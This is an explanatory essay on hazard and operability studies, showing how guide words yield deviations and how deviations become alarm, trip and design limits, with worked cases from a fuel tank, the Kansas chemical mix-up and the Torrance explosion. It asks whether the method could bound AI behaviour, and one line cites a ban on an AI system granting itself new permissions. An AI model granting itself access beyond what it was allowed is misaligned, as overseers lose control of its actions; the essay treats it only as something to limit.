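# HAZOP deviation analysis as a source of operating limits, for process plants and for AI

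## What a HAZOP is and what a process limit is

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team systematically searches the design of a process plant for ways the plant could depart from what its designers intended. Process plants, such as refineries, chemical factories and fuel depots, store, move, heat or react materials in bulk. The team works through the drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. For each departure it can imagine, such as "more pressure" or "no flow", it records the possible causes, the harm that could follow and any existing safeguards. Engineers developed the method for chemical plants in the 1960s. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Managing Process Safety* (2025), a handbook chapter for safety professionals, now lists written procedures and software development among the method's uses.

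A process limit is a value of a measured quantity, such as temperature or level, at which a person or machine has to act, or beyond which the equipment may fail. A large plant may have hundreds. American safety rules require companies to record these limits and what happens when the plant goes past them, as the consultants Jim Klein and Jim Thompson explained in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*.

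### Four levels on one tank

British regulators and industry set up the Process Safety Leadership Group after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the group worked out the limits for an actual fuel tank. The tank is 20 meters tall, holds about 10,000 cubic meters and takes in fuel at up to 1,200 cubic meters an hour. A roof inside the tank floats on the fuel and rises as the tank fills. The fuel level is the quantity to watch, and the group set four values for it.

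The tank's structure sets the highest value. A stiffening spar sits inside the shell 0.25 meters below the top, and the floating roof is 0.25 meters deep, so the roof strikes the spar once the fuel reaches 19.5 meters. That is the tank's design limit, the value beyond which the equipment may fail. For a chemical reactor, the design limit may instead be the temperature at which the reaction runs away. The tank's safe operating limit, the value at which a predetermined action must be taken to keep the plant safe, is 19.42 meters. Here the action is a trip, in which an automatic device cuts off the incoming fuel. An alarm sounds at 19.22 meters, and an operator then has to stop the flow. The normal window, the range the designers intend for everyday operation, ends at 19.02 meters, where the control system or the operator finishes an ordinary delivery.

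| Rung | Fuel level | What happens there | Time to the next rung at full flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the normal window | 19.02 m | The delivery ends | 5 minutes |
| Alarm | 19.22 m | An operator stops the flow | 5 minutes |
| Safe operating limit | 19.42 m | The trip cuts off the flow | 2 minutes |
| Design limit | 19.50 m | The floating roof strikes the spar | – |

All four values lie within the top meter of the tank. At full flow, the fuel would take twelve minutes to rise from the first to the last. Each gap between values is the height the fuel gains at that flow while people or devices respond to the lower one.

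Each limit backs up the one below it, because the group assumed that the control system, the alarm and the trip each had some probability of failing. It intended the alarm mainly to reduce how often the trip has to work. It kept the normal fill level close to the alarm level to avoid wasting capacity, but far enough below it that a surge or the expansion of warming fuel would not set off the alarm.

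*Control systems*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, assigns ordinary process control to keep the plant within its normal operating limits and automatic hazard termination to keep it within its safe operating limits. The two functions also need separate hardware. If a high-level alarm and a high-level trip read the same sensor, one broken sensor disables both, and the Australian Institute of Health and Safety does not count them as independent.

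A badly chosen setting can go unnoticed as long as nothing tests it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2023) described a plant where maintenance staff checked the "high-high" devices, the last level detectors before an overflow, on several solvent tanks and found them set to activate at 99%. The tanks had never overflowed only because the person who ordered the solvent bought just enough to fill them to 85%, a habit that no procedure recorded. A high percentage does not by itself make a setting unsafe, though. The British tank trips at 99.6% of its design limit, but each meter of its height holds about 500 cubic meters, so the last eight centimeters still take two minutes to fill.

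Most quantities also need a series of limits on the low side. A table in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade magazine, includes a low alarm and a low-low trip alongside the high ones. It also distinguishes the process safety time, which runs from the start of a failure to the harmful event if no safeguard acts, from the time available for the trip to act. The trip has only the last part of the process safety time, from when the process reaches the trip's set point to when it would reach the design limit.

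The names of these limits vary between companies and countries. Klein and Thompson describe a process with a normal range of 100 to 120°C. Outside that range is a response zone, where operators or the control system bring the temperature back. The zone ends at what American rules call the "safe limit", which corresponds to the fuel tank's design limit. Some processes have a further buffer before the worst can happen, but many do not. Many companies also use the phrase "safe operating limits", which Klein and Thompson think can cause confusion because it does not appear in the rules. The term *operating window* in AIChE's glossary covers all the conditions under which equipment can function without failure, which is wider than the tank's normal window.

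Setting limits is harder than agreeing on what to call them. *From theory to practice* (Senthilvelan, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies still struggle to work out what their limits should be. Some set them so close to normal operation that the plant loses flexibility, while others set them so close to the design threshold that too little margin remains.

### The team, the drawings and the worksheet

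The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people. The chair knows the method well and is independent of the plant's operator. For a new chemical plant, the others could be the project's design engineer, the process engineer who developed the drawings, an electrical engineer, an instrument engineer and the manager who will run the plant. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes. Someone other than the chair should keep the minutes.

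The HAZOP leader's job is to draw problems out of the team. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, argues that a leader who recognizes a hazard from an earlier study should still let the team find it, because a team loses motivation when it is given the answers. Crawley, a co-author of the British guides to best practice in HAZOP, also warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and that the leader should then stop, even if the team is halfway through examining a vessel. For long studies, the Department of Planning advises sessions of no more than half a day. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides, set the limit at two hours.

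The team works mainly from the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of the plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. It also uses equipment data sheets, safety data on the materials, heat and material balances, and the procedures for starting up and shutting down. A HAZOP is most useful early, while changes are cheap, but documents this detailed require a nearly complete design. Companies therefore usually hold it as a final check on the detailed design, before construction begins. They also run HAZOPs on existing plants, particularly before modifying them.

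A node is the section of plant that the team studies at one time. It may be a length of pipe, a vessel or, when the team studies a procedure, a single step. The design intent is what the node is meant to do and the values it is meant to keep. A parameter is one aspect of that intent, such as flow, pressure, temperature or composition. For the fuel tank, the node could be the tank with its filling line, and the design intent could be to receive fuel at up to 1,200 cubic meters an hour and keep its level no higher than 19.02 meters, which makes level one of the parameters. The team combines each parameter with guide words, a short fixed list that includes "no", "more" and "reverse". Every combination that makes sense, such as "more level", is a deviation to examine.

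In the New South Wales procedure, someone marks the chosen pipe on the diagram with a pale felt pen, and the process designer explains the pipe's purpose and operating conditions. The chair then goes through the guide words. After the last one, the team fully highlights the pipe, marks agreed changes on the drawing in red, and moves to the next pipe.

What the team concludes goes into a worksheet. The heading identifies the node, the drawing and its revision, and each row deals with one deviation. The New South Wales Department of Planning prints a completed example for an invented refinery that recovers kerosene from used cleaning solvent. One of its nodes is the distillation column, the vessel in which the kerosene boils off. In slightly plainer words, one row runs:

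| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High level | Fault in the level controller | Liquid floods the outlet line of the reboiler, the column's heater, which stops working | None | High-level alarm, independent of the level controller, set below that line | Instrument engineer |

A safeguard is anything that prevents or reduces the consequence of a deviation. Haugen and Rausand distinguish five kinds: those that detect a deviation, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating, or relieve the process after it has happened. The tank's alarm detects the deviation, its trip stops escalation, and a pressure relief valve on a reactor relieves the process. Many teams write down only the deviations that call for action. The Department of Planning accepts this but still wants the existing safeguards recorded, so that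 nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for.

In the example report, the row from the kerosene column places the alarm above the normal control level and below the reboiler line but gives no number for its height. Other rows call for a high-pressure alarm with a trip and a high-temperature alarm that shuts off the furnace gas, without giving a pressure or a temperature. This fits the Department of Planning's description of the meeting's purpose, which is to find problems and leave difficult ones to be solved later.

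### From a phenol plant to an international standard

HAZOP comes from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Crawley traces it to a 1964 study of the design for a new phenol plant, though Haugen and Rausand date the groundwork to 1963. ICI had reason to look for a new method because it was building much larger plants than before, and one of them took about three years to reach full capacity. The phenol team began with method study, a technique for improving factory work by questioning every step of it. The team first asked what alternatives there were to each part of the design, and later asked how each part could deviate instead. ICI tried the developed method on a boiler plant in 1968.

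H. G. Lawley's paper "Operability Studies and Hazard Analysis" brought the method into the open literature in 1974, and the Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, published a guide in 1977. The international standard, IEC 61882, was published in 2001 and revised in 2016. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), the second edition drops the first's guidance that a team should have at least four people and rarely more than seven. It also states that working out remedies is not a primary objective of a study, although the team should record any recommendations it has.

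The standard is meant to serve many industries, so it replaces some of the chemical engineers' terms. It calls a node a "part", which can be a piece of hardware or a step in a sequence of operations. It calls a parameter a "characteristic" or, in the later edition, a "property". Neither definition depends on pipes or fluids, and teams have since used the method well outside the chemical industry.

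This raises two questions. For process plants, how much of each value on a ladder like the fuel tank's does a HAZOP supply, and how much has to come from elsewhere? Could the same procedure, applied to an AI system instead of a tank, supply usable bounds on its behavior, meaning numerical or categorical limits on what the system may do?

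## How guide words turn design intent into deviations

A limit guards against a particular deviation, so a HAZOP team has to name the deviation before anyone can set the limit. The team uses seven guide words, each describing one way events can differ from the design intent. The meanings in the table below follow Primatech, a process safety consultancy, and the examples all concern a delivery into the 20-meter fuel tank.

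| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The plant achieves none of the intention, and nothing else happens | No fuel reaches the tank |
| More | A quantity is greater than intended | The level rises above 19.02 m |
| Less | A quantity is smaller than intended | Fuel arrives more slowly than planned |
| As well as | The plant achieves all of the intention, and something else happens too | Water comes in with the fuel |
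| Part of | The plant achieves only some of the intention | The fuel arrives without one of its additives |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intention happens | Fuel runs back out through the filling line |
| Other than | The plant achieves none of the intention, and something quite different happens | Another liquid arrives instead of fuel |

Practitioners vary the list of seven guide words. In *Hazard & Operability Studies*, Lihou replaces "as well as" and "other than" with "also" and "other", leaves out "part of", and adds "fluctuation", "early" and "late". Haugen and Rausand keep all seven and add several more, including "before", "after" and "where else". The New South Wales Department of Planning prints the seven alongside a ready-made list of deviations for pipes and vessels, which includes high, low, zero and reverse flow.

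### Combining a word with a parameter

Combining a guide word with a parameter gives a deviation, such as "more level" on the fuel tank. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, list twenty parameters that teams commonly examine, from flow and temperature to stirring, viscosity and particle size. Seven guide words and twenty parameters make 140 pairs for each node, many of them useless.

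"No temperature" is the standard example of a guide word and parameter that make no sense together. Everything has a temperature, and Lihou points out that the phrase could only mean absolute zero, −273°C. Lihou also considers "reverse pressure" meaningless. A team worried about a vacuum in a vessel can record it as "less pressure" instead, as Mocellin and colleagues do.

Other pairs sound like nonsense until someone rephrases them. For "as well as flow", Primatech advises the team to ask what else can happen while the material is flowing. One answer is a chemical reaction, such as monomers, the small molecules from which plastics are made, linking together inside a pipe and blocking it. Another is foaming, so a single pair can yield two deviations. "Other than flow" can also yield "chemical reaction", if the material reacts instead of flowing, but "more flow" cannot, because "more" only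 means a larger amount of the same thing.

Composition works in a similar way. "As well as composition" means contamination, and "part of composition" means a missing component. If all the components are present but in the wrong proportions, Primatech prefers to treat the ratio of materials as a separate parameter and apply "other than", "more", "less" or even "reverse" to it. Lihou puts unexpected proportions under composition and "other", and contamination under flow and "also". Two teams can therefore identify the same hazard through different pairs of parameter and guide word. This does no harm as long as both teams identify it, but it makes the number of completed pairs a poor measure of how thorough a study was.

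When the team studies a procedure, the parameter is an action. Suppose a maintenance step is to replace a check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction. "Reverse" then means that the worker installs the valve backwards. If the step is to replace a gasket, the seal between two pipe ends, "other than" means that the worker installs a gasket of the wrong specification.

Under the international standard, the study leader should choose the applicable pairs in advance, which saves the team from working through the useless ones. Primatech accepts this as normal practice but wants the team to be free to suggest further interpretations, and warns that American regulators may cite a company whose team could not.

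### Deviations, causes and consequences

Beginners often confuse a deviation with its cause or consequence. If a worker installs a replacement check valve backwards, a beginner may call the deviation "improper maintenance", which Primatech classifies as the cause of the backwards installation. If the worker fits the wrong gasket, the beginner may call the deviation a "leak", which is a consequence. Lihou gives the example of a cooling-water circuit whose design intent is to keep water circulating at a certain rate and temperature. If the pump fails, the deviation is that circulation stops, and the pump failure is its cause.

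The same event can be a deviation at one node and a cause at another. A check valve installed backwards is a deviation in a study of the maintenance procedure, but it is one cause of "no flow" in a study of the pipe that contains it.

A worked example in ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, shows the columns kept apart. A tanker pumps fuel through a hose to another ship at 500 liters a minute. Slightly condensed, three of the rows run:

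| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Closed valve at the pump inlet | The pump runs dry, and may break and leak fuel into the sea | Operator's training; a local stop button | A cut-out that stops a dry pump |
| Reverse flow | Fuel siphons back as the crew disconnects the hose | Fuel spills on the ship, with a risk of fire | The operator first closes a valve by hand | A non-return valve |
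| More flow | The hose or a pipe bursts | Fuel pours into the sea, with a risk of fire | The hose and pipes can take 7 bar; the pump delivers at most 3 | Plans for spills; a review of firefighting equipment |

The example gives a closed valve at the pump outlet and a blocked line or filter as two further causes of "no flow". A low-flow alarm would respond to all three causes, because it measures the deviation. Deviations are therefore useful for setting limits, since operators can monitor one quantity without foreseeing every reason it might go wrong.

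The example also shows that the deviations a team finds depend on how it interprets each parameter. Primatech notes that "flow" may mean a rate or a total quantity. The Ministry's "more flow" row covers a burst hose. But the tanker's tank holds 50 cubic meters and the receiving tank only 20, so even at the intended rate, the pump would fill an empty receiving tank in 40 minutes with fuel still left to send. The crew measures the level by dipping the tank by hand. Applying "more" to the total quantity would lead the team to consider an overflow, which has no row in this short teaching example.

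Teams also have to assess consequences separately from safeguards, because only then can they judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Lihou tells them to record what would happen if the existing protection did nothing. In one example, a valve closes by mistake and sets off an alarm in the control room. A team that ignores the alarm when assessing consequences might find that the closed valve would overpressure the upstream equipment and risk a fire unless someone corrected it within three minutes. If the team instead assumes that the operator will respond to the alarm, it might record only minimal consequences.

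### Changes of quantity and changes of kind

The guide words "more" and "less" put the values of one quantity in order. If a fuel level of 19.5 meters is dangerous, 19.6 meters is at least as dangerous, so it makes sense to look for a value the level should not exceed. The guide word indicates whether to look for a maximum or a minimum, but it doesn't give the value.

The remaining words, apart from "no", describe changes of kind. Mocellin and colleagues class "as well as" and "part of" as qualitative modifications, and "reverse" and "other than" as substitutions. The New South Wales table lists "as well as" and "part of" as quantitative, probably by misprint, since its examples of "as well as" are impurities and an extra phase, such as gas in a liquid. "No" can belong to either group. When the parameter is a measured quantity, "no" means zero, and in the New South Wales kerosene example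 the entries for zero flow repeat those for low flow. When the parameter is an action, "no" means nobody performed it.

The same division would apply to an AI system. A spending limit restricts a quantity, while a ban on the system granting itself new permissions rules out a kind of action.

**Other than.** An accident at the MGPI Processing plant in Atchison, Kansas, in October 2016 shows why a change of kind may not yield a numerical operating limit. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a truck driver delivering sulfuric acid connected the hose to the wrong fill line. About 4,000 gallons of acid went into a tank that held 5,850 gallons of sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The mixture gave off a cloud containing chlorine. Officials advised 11,000 people to stay indoors. More than 140 residents, four employees and the driver sought medical attention.

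The driver had checked the air pressure in the truck's tank and looked for leaks before opening the valves. Testing the truck's contents would not have helped either, because the laboratory later confirmed that it held the expected 30% acid. Only the destination was wrong, since the same acid at the same pressure and flow would have been an ordinary delivery if it had gone into the acid tank.

The plant had padlocked caps on the fill lines to prevent this. But a ring was missing from the hypochlorite cap, so the padlock could not secure it, and the driver found both lines open. The CSB reports that MGPI later separated the connection points, gave them unique locks and fittings, put up signs, and introduced new rules for handling keys and for the order of unloading. These identity checks make it hard to connect a hose to the wrong pipe, whatever the flow or pressure.

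The guide word **as well as** covers unwanted additions, which a plant can often keep out entirely. In the New South Wales example, moist air could enter the refinery's hot-oil system through a vent. Water would condense in the oil as it cooled, and could cause a steam explosion when the oil was reheated. The follow-up analysis recommended a constant blanket of nitrogen to keep the moisture out, and a constant trickle of nitrogen for the distillation column, which could otherwise suck in air as it cooled after a shutdown. Neither recommendation sets a limit on how much water or air is acceptable.

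The refinery could have set an operating limit on water in the oil. Water content is measurable, so engineers could choose a maximum and have an alarm sound above it. They would need to know how much water the oil can hold before reheating becomes dangerous. The guide word "as well as" would have led them to consider water as a contaminant, and the rest of the work would be the same as for "more water".

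Haugen and Rausand's example of **part of** is a system of which only part shuts down. The usual answer to an incomplete action is an interlock, a device that blocks a step until a condition holds. For batch processes, which make a product in a sequence of steps, the Ministry of Defence wants the team to know which interlocks are active in each step and what has to be true before the next step begins. That condition may be yes or no, such as whether a valve is closed, or a number, such as a temperature the batch has to reach. The Ministry also mentions "watchdogs", timers that raise an alarm if, for example, an action is unfinished after 30 minutes.

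The New South Wales table illustrates "reverse" with someone injecting acid instead of alkali to control pH, the measure of how acidic a liquid is. A pH alarm with a numerical limit would detect that mistake. For reverse flow, a non-return valve may be enough. Where it is not, engineers can require one side of a connection to stay at a higher pressure than the other, because fluids flow from higher to lower pressure.

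The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Investigation Report* describes what happened when a plant relied on such a barrier but monitored a different measurement. In February 2015, a unit at the California refinery that breaks heavy oil into gasoline was idling while workers prepared to repair a machine. One side of the unit contained hydrocarbons. The other contained air and an electrostatic precipitator, a dust filter that produces sparks. Two barriers were supposed to keep the sides apart. One was a layer of powdered catalyst resting on a closed valve. The other was steam, which held the reactor at a higher pressure than the neighboring distillation column so that hydrocarbons could not flow back from the column.

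The valve had eroded over six years, and the catalyst had leaked away through it. That left the steam as the remaining barrier, but some of it was escaping where the workers needed to be. To reduce the leak, operators cut the steam flow from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500. They relied on a 2012 procedure that set a minimum of 2,000 pounds an hour. A leak in a heat exchanger had also raised the pressure in the column above its usual level. Hydrocarbons flowed back into the reactor, passed through the eroded valve to the air side and exploded in the precipitator.

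The steam flow had stayed at almost four times its minimum of 2,000 pounds an hour. The minimum failed because steam flow was only a stand-in for the pressure difference, and ExxonMobil had not checked whether the minimum was still enough with steam leaking through the valve. The refinery later set limits for the steam pressure barrier itself, according to the CSB. AFPM's *FCC Process Safety*, workshop slides from the American refiners' trade association, also advises operators of such units to keep the pressure difference across the valves positive while catalyst circulates with steam.

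A change of kind can therefore have a numerical limit if some measurable quantity reliably changes with it. That quantity is a pressure difference for reverse flow and a concentration for contamination. But someone has to find the quantity and check that it still tracks the deviation when plant conditions change. The driver in Kansas had no such quantity available, so the safeguard had to restrict which pipe the hose could fit.

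### Can seven words express every deviation?

Primatech says that a team can generate "any conceivable deviation from design intent" by applying one of the standard guide words to a parameter. The New South Wales Department of Planning writes that the words ensure the team's questions will explore every conceivable way of deviating. The Ministry of Defence credits them with complete coverage of all possible problems. Each claim is stronger than the last. Even if the guide words can describe everything that could go wrong in a plant, the team may not think of all of it.

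Primatech's claim about what the words can express is largely a matter of logic. A plant can achieve all, some or none of an intention, and something else may or may not happen besides. This gives six cases:

| | Nothing else happens | Something else happens |
|---|---|---|
| All of the intention achieved | Normal operation | As well as |
| Some of it achieved | Part of | "Part of" and "as well as" together |
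| None of it achieved | No | Other than |

"More" and "less" cover differences of amount, and "reverse" applies when what happens instead is the opposite of the intention. One of the six cases needs two guide words at once, but the table covers every case.

This completeness requires some very broad guide words. "Other than" covers every substitute event that nobody has thought of, without suggesting any of them. The New South Wales table gives "miscellaneous" as one meaning of "other than", and lists start-up, shutdown, catalyst changes and corrosion under it.

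This also explains why practitioners keep adding words to a list that is supposedly complete. Most of the additions can be restated using the original guide words. "Early" is "less" time before a step begins, "where else" is "other than" applied to a destination, and Lihou's "fluctuation", in which the plant meets the intention only some of the time, is a form of "part of". The extra words add little meaning, but a team that hears "where else" is more likely to think of the wrong tank than one that hears "other than". CENELEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the European edition of the international standard, also treats guide words as prompts. It describes the technique's aim as stimulating the participants' imagination, and it presents its table of basic guide words as an example.

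Primatech says its claim holds only if the team defines the design intent in full. The team can apply a guide word only to a parameter that somebody has listed. Lihou gives the example of corrosion. Designers don't intend a pipe to corrode, but they expect it to last a certain number of years, which assumes that it corrodes no faster than a certain rate. Unless the team writes down that assumption, the guide words are unlikely to lead it to consider corrosion. Once it does, "more corrosion" is an ordinary deviation, and the team can look for the number that defines it.

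According to Primatech, there is no universal standard for what a design intent statement should contain, and teams often pick parameters from a checklist. It recommends describing the intent of each node first, then drawing the parameters from that description. The international standard gives some guidance by listing inputs, outputs, functions, activities, sources and destinations as elements of design intent. A team that wrote down the destination of each delivery at the Kansas plant would have had a parameter for the guide word "other than".

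The team must still decide how much detail to put under each heading. Primatech advises including every aspect whose deviation could lead to an accident within the scope of the study. This is somewhat circular, because the design intent statement is meant to help the team find dangerous deviations, but the team would need to know them already to write it. In practice, teams get around this by using people and prompts from outside the design. Primatech suggests including maintenance staff, a control engineer and a senior engineer who has never worked on the process. The standard's second edition recommends considering access, isolation and the working environment, then finishing with a common-sense check against a checklist.

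Isolation, the secure separation of equipment from the rest of the plant, shows why these prompts matter. It is easy to overlook because it is not part of the equipment's normal operation. Lihou lists "isolate" as a parameter and warns that, without proper means of isolation, operators may have to improvise. At Torrance, the workers could not isolate the machine they wanted to repair by the company's usual safe methods, so they were using the 2012 procedure, with its minimum steam flow.

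Even when the design intent is fully stated, guide words produce deviations one at a time, so combinations need separate attention. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that HAZOP concentrates on single failures, but the Torrance explosion required an eroded valve, too little steam and high pressure in the column at the same time. Each of these is easy to express as a deviation on its own. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the method's formal structure can make a study feel comprehensive without guaranteeing that the team has identified every important deviation. How many the team does identify has to be measured, because it can't be deduced from the logic of the guide words.

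## How a deviation becomes an alarm, trip or limit setting

A deviation such as "more pressure" has a direction but no number. To set a number, engineers first decide which causes are credible and how far each would move the process variable if nothing stopped it. They compare that value with the design limit and work out how long the plant would take to reach the limit. That time determines whether an operator, a trip or a relief device can respond, and how far below the design limit the response has to begin. For serious accidents, engineers then use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate whether the safeguards together make the accident rare enough.

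*Integrated approach for HAZOP, LOPA and Alarm Rationalisation Reviews* (Matiti, Southward and Tullio, 2021) includes the worksheets for one scenario at a plant that exports liquefied natural gas. The scenario involves an evaporator that heats seawater, producing steam and brine. Its design pressure is 0.5 kg/cm² gauge, which means about half an atmosphere above atmospheric pressure. Absolute pressure is measured from a vacuum instead.

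### The cause and the largest excursion

The deviation in the worksheet is misdirected flow. Someone opens a valve by mistake, and seawater meant for the evaporator flows into a brine pipe. With less seawater to take up the heat, the temperature and pressure in the evaporator rise. The team judged that this could release hot steam and brine and kill one or two people. The deviation is a change of kind ("other than", applied to the flow's destination), but it leads to a change of quantity, so the plant can guard against it with pressure limits.

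The team then needed a frequency for the cause. Matiti and colleagues took theirs from a guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). In the guide, a control loop or a pump fails about once in ten years. Human error occurs once a year in a task people do more than once a week, once in ten years in one they do between weekly and monthly, and once in a hundred years in anything rarer. Opening the wrong valve fell into the middle group, at 0.1 a year. Because the rates go up in steps of ten, a task people do slightly more than once a week gets ten times the error rate of one they do slightly less often.

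Teams also drop causes they consider not credible. At this plant, they dropped events that would take several shifts to develop, provided an independent alert measured the quantity concerned. They assumed that an incoming shift would notice the problem. Matiti and colleagues report that this sharply reduced the number of alarms, but it depends on shifts handing over properly.

For each remaining cause, the team estimates the largest excursion with no safeguard acting. This is easy when the source of pressure has a fixed maximum. *Waves of Safety* (Jablonski, Zacharzewska and colleagues, 2025) describes a 140-liter vessel at the chemical company Bayer, with a design pressure of 3 bar, that workers empty with compressed air. The air supply reaches 7 bar, so the pressure in the vessel cannot exceed 7 bar. Two pumps in series feed a filter at Bayer with a design pressure of 4 bar, and they can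 raise its pressure to 15.5 bar if someone closes the downstream valve. For the evaporator, the team expected a temperature of up to 125°C and a pressure above 1.3 kg/cm² gauge.

### Comparing the excursion with the design limit

A vessel does not normally break as soon as it passes its design pressure. Matiti and colleagues treated a leak as credible only above 1.3 times the design pressure, and a rupture as the outcome above three times. The factor of 1.3 comes from the hydrotest, in which the manufacturer fills a vessel with water and pressurizes it beyond its design pressure to prove its strength. For the evaporator, 1.3 times the design pressure is 0.65 kg/cm², and the expected excursion is at least twice that. (The excursion of 1.3 kg/cm² and the factor of 1.3 are the same number by coincidence.)

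The lower threshold has some independent support. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Response of large pressure vessels in the process industries to excess pressure* (2020) concludes that damage should not begin below the hydrotest pressure, which is at least 30% above the maximum allowable pressure, but that no such prediction can be made for nozzles and flanges, the joints where pipes meet the vessel. It reproduces a CCPS table in which leaks in flanges and piping become more likely from 21% above the maximum allowable pressure. A team that rules out any leak below 1.3 times that pressure may therefore overlook leaks at the joints, even if it is right about the vessel's wall.

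The threshold for rupture is less certain because it depends on the design code. HSE calculates that an intact vessel built to the British code could burst at 2.35 times its maximum allowable pressure, and that a cracked vessel that had passed an assessment could burst at twice its maximum. American vessels from the second half of the twentieth century generally had a larger margin, and a widely used American guide assumes that they burst at four times their maximum allowable pressure. The reviewers could not tell what experimental evidence supported that assumption.

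The evaporator worksheet gives the ratio of expected pressure to design pressure as 1.54, which is probably a ratio of absolute pressures. The gauge pressures beside it, 1.3 and 0.5 kg/cm², give a ratio of 2.6. Adding an atmosphere, 1.03 kg/cm², to both gives 2.33 divided by 1.53, or 1.52. The team probably worked out the expected pressure from the worksheet's temperature of 125°C, at which steam has an absolute pressure of about 2.37 kg/cm². Dividing that by 1.53 gives about 1.54.

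The load on a vessel's wall comes from the difference between the pressures inside and outside, so the gauge ratio is the one to compare with a hydrotest. Here the gauge ratio is 2.6 and the absolute ratio is 1.54. Both fall between 1.3 and 3, the range that indicates a leak. But the gauge ratio is also above 2.35, where HSE calculates that some vessels could burst. HSE's figure may not apply here, since the evaporator's design pressure is just under the 0.5 bar at which European rules for pressure equipment begin. Still, the absolute ratio makes a rupture look less likely than it is. If the expected pressure were 0.9 kg/cm² gauge, the gauge ratio would be 1.8 and the absolute ratio 1.26, and a team using the absolute ratio would dismiss the leak.

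The size of the excursion also affects how reliable the safeguards need to be. Bayer used to give its second-highest severity rating, which covers deaths on the site, to most cases of gas overpressure in vessels larger than 10 liters. Its new method multiplies the vessel's design pressure by its volume, as a measure of stored energy, and then adjusts for how far the pressure can exceed the design value. Jablonski and colleagues report that the rating for the 140-liter vessel dropped two levels, to moderate injuries. For a distillation column that steam could take to 1.2 times its design pressure, the rating dropped one level, and Bayer no longer needed a planned upgrade to the trip. The method considers only the pressure wave from a bursting vessel, so it would not be enough for the evaporator, where the danger is hot steam.

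### How much time is left

EEMUA, a British engineering users' association, says in its definition, *Process Safety Time*, that the safety system should be able to respond within the process safety time even under worst-case conditions. But that time starts with the failure, so it includes the time the process takes to reach the trip's set point. A speaker on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* called the definition only partially helpful for deciding how fast equipment has to be, and described a proposal for a separate term, "Maximum Equipment Response Time".

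Many engineers simply count from the set point. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the standard definition but calculate:

Time available = (value at the harmful event − set point) ÷ rate of change

The calculation uses the equipment's design limit because the value at which the equipment fails is uncertain. The result is then checked with a computer simulation of the plant, because real temperatures and pressures rarely change at a steady rate.

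Akintoye and Harrow applied this to a distillation column and its compressor at a plant making para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. The compressor's outlet normally ran at 62°C, with an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. The column normally ran at 0.6 bar, with a set point of 0.9 bar and a limit of 5.3 bar. The third case was a falling liquid level. In all three cases, the simulated time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as a minimum for an operator's response, even though the column's limit was almost six times its set point. They concluded that none of the alarms could count as a safety layer.

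Other sources allow operators less time. The British fuel tank described earlier has five minutes between its alarm and its trip. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* also describes a company that timed its staff in emergency exercises and then allowed them a cautious ten minutes to respond on all its tanks. On one tank, which had no automatic trip, the level rose by 2.43 meters an hour, or about 0.4 meters in ten minutes. The company put its final alarm 0.4 meters below the overfill level, an earlier alarm 0.4 meters below that, and the normal fill level another 0.4 meters down.

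However much time is allowed, it has to cover noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out. The British group warned that LOPA teams often find the right response obvious and assume it will take very little time. It advised them to think of a new operator, or an experienced one who has never seen that alarm.

There is plenty of time to respond to the evaporator alarm. After it sounds at 0.1 kg/cm², the pressure takes two hours to reach 0.3 kg/cm², where a controller activates, and more than twelve hours to reach the point of release. Matiti and colleagues allow 15 minutes for the response: five for the control room to contact a field technician, five for the technician to walk to the equipment, and five to check it and close the valve.

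A trip is much faster than a person, but it still takes time. According to PTQ, a temperature sensor in a protective pocket may take 5 to 40 seconds to register a change, and an air-driven shutdown valve typically takes half a second to a second per inch of diameter. A common rule of thumb is that the whole trip should respond in less than half the time available after the set point is reached. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, considers the rule somewhat arbitrary. Because valves stick and sensors foul, the margin lets the response become twice as slow before the trip fails. Doubling over ten years is a slowdown of about 7% a year. Dearden suggests planning for 0.5% a year for electrical parts that don't foul, 2% for valves in clean service, and 7% for dirty service without better data.

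### Choosing the safeguards

Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, gives the usual order of safeguards as the control system, alarms, trips and relief valves. If an operator would not have time to respond, the plant needs a trip. If a trip would also be too slow, the plant needs a relief device or a design that can withstand the excursion.

One of the evaporator's three safeguards is a bursting disc, a thin plate that breaks at a chosen pressure and lets the contents out.

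| Gauge pressure | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.1 kg/cm² | An alarm sounds, and a technician closes the wrongly opened valve |
| 0.3 kg/cm² | A pressure controller diverts flow to the drain |
| 0.5 kg/cm² | The bursting disc opens, at the design pressure |
| 0.65 kg/cm² | A leak becomes credible, at 1.3 times the design pressure |
| Above 1.3 kg/cm² | Expected excursion if no safeguard acts |

Here the alarm comes before the controller, the reverse of Gould's order. If nobody responds to the alarm, the controller diverts some of the flow and the evaporator runs less efficiently. In their separate alarm review, Matiti and colleagues gave the alarm low priority because of that minor consequence, even though it comes at the start of a scenario that could kill someone. The worksheets list the settings of 0.1 and 0.3 but don't show how they were chosen.

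### The LOPA check

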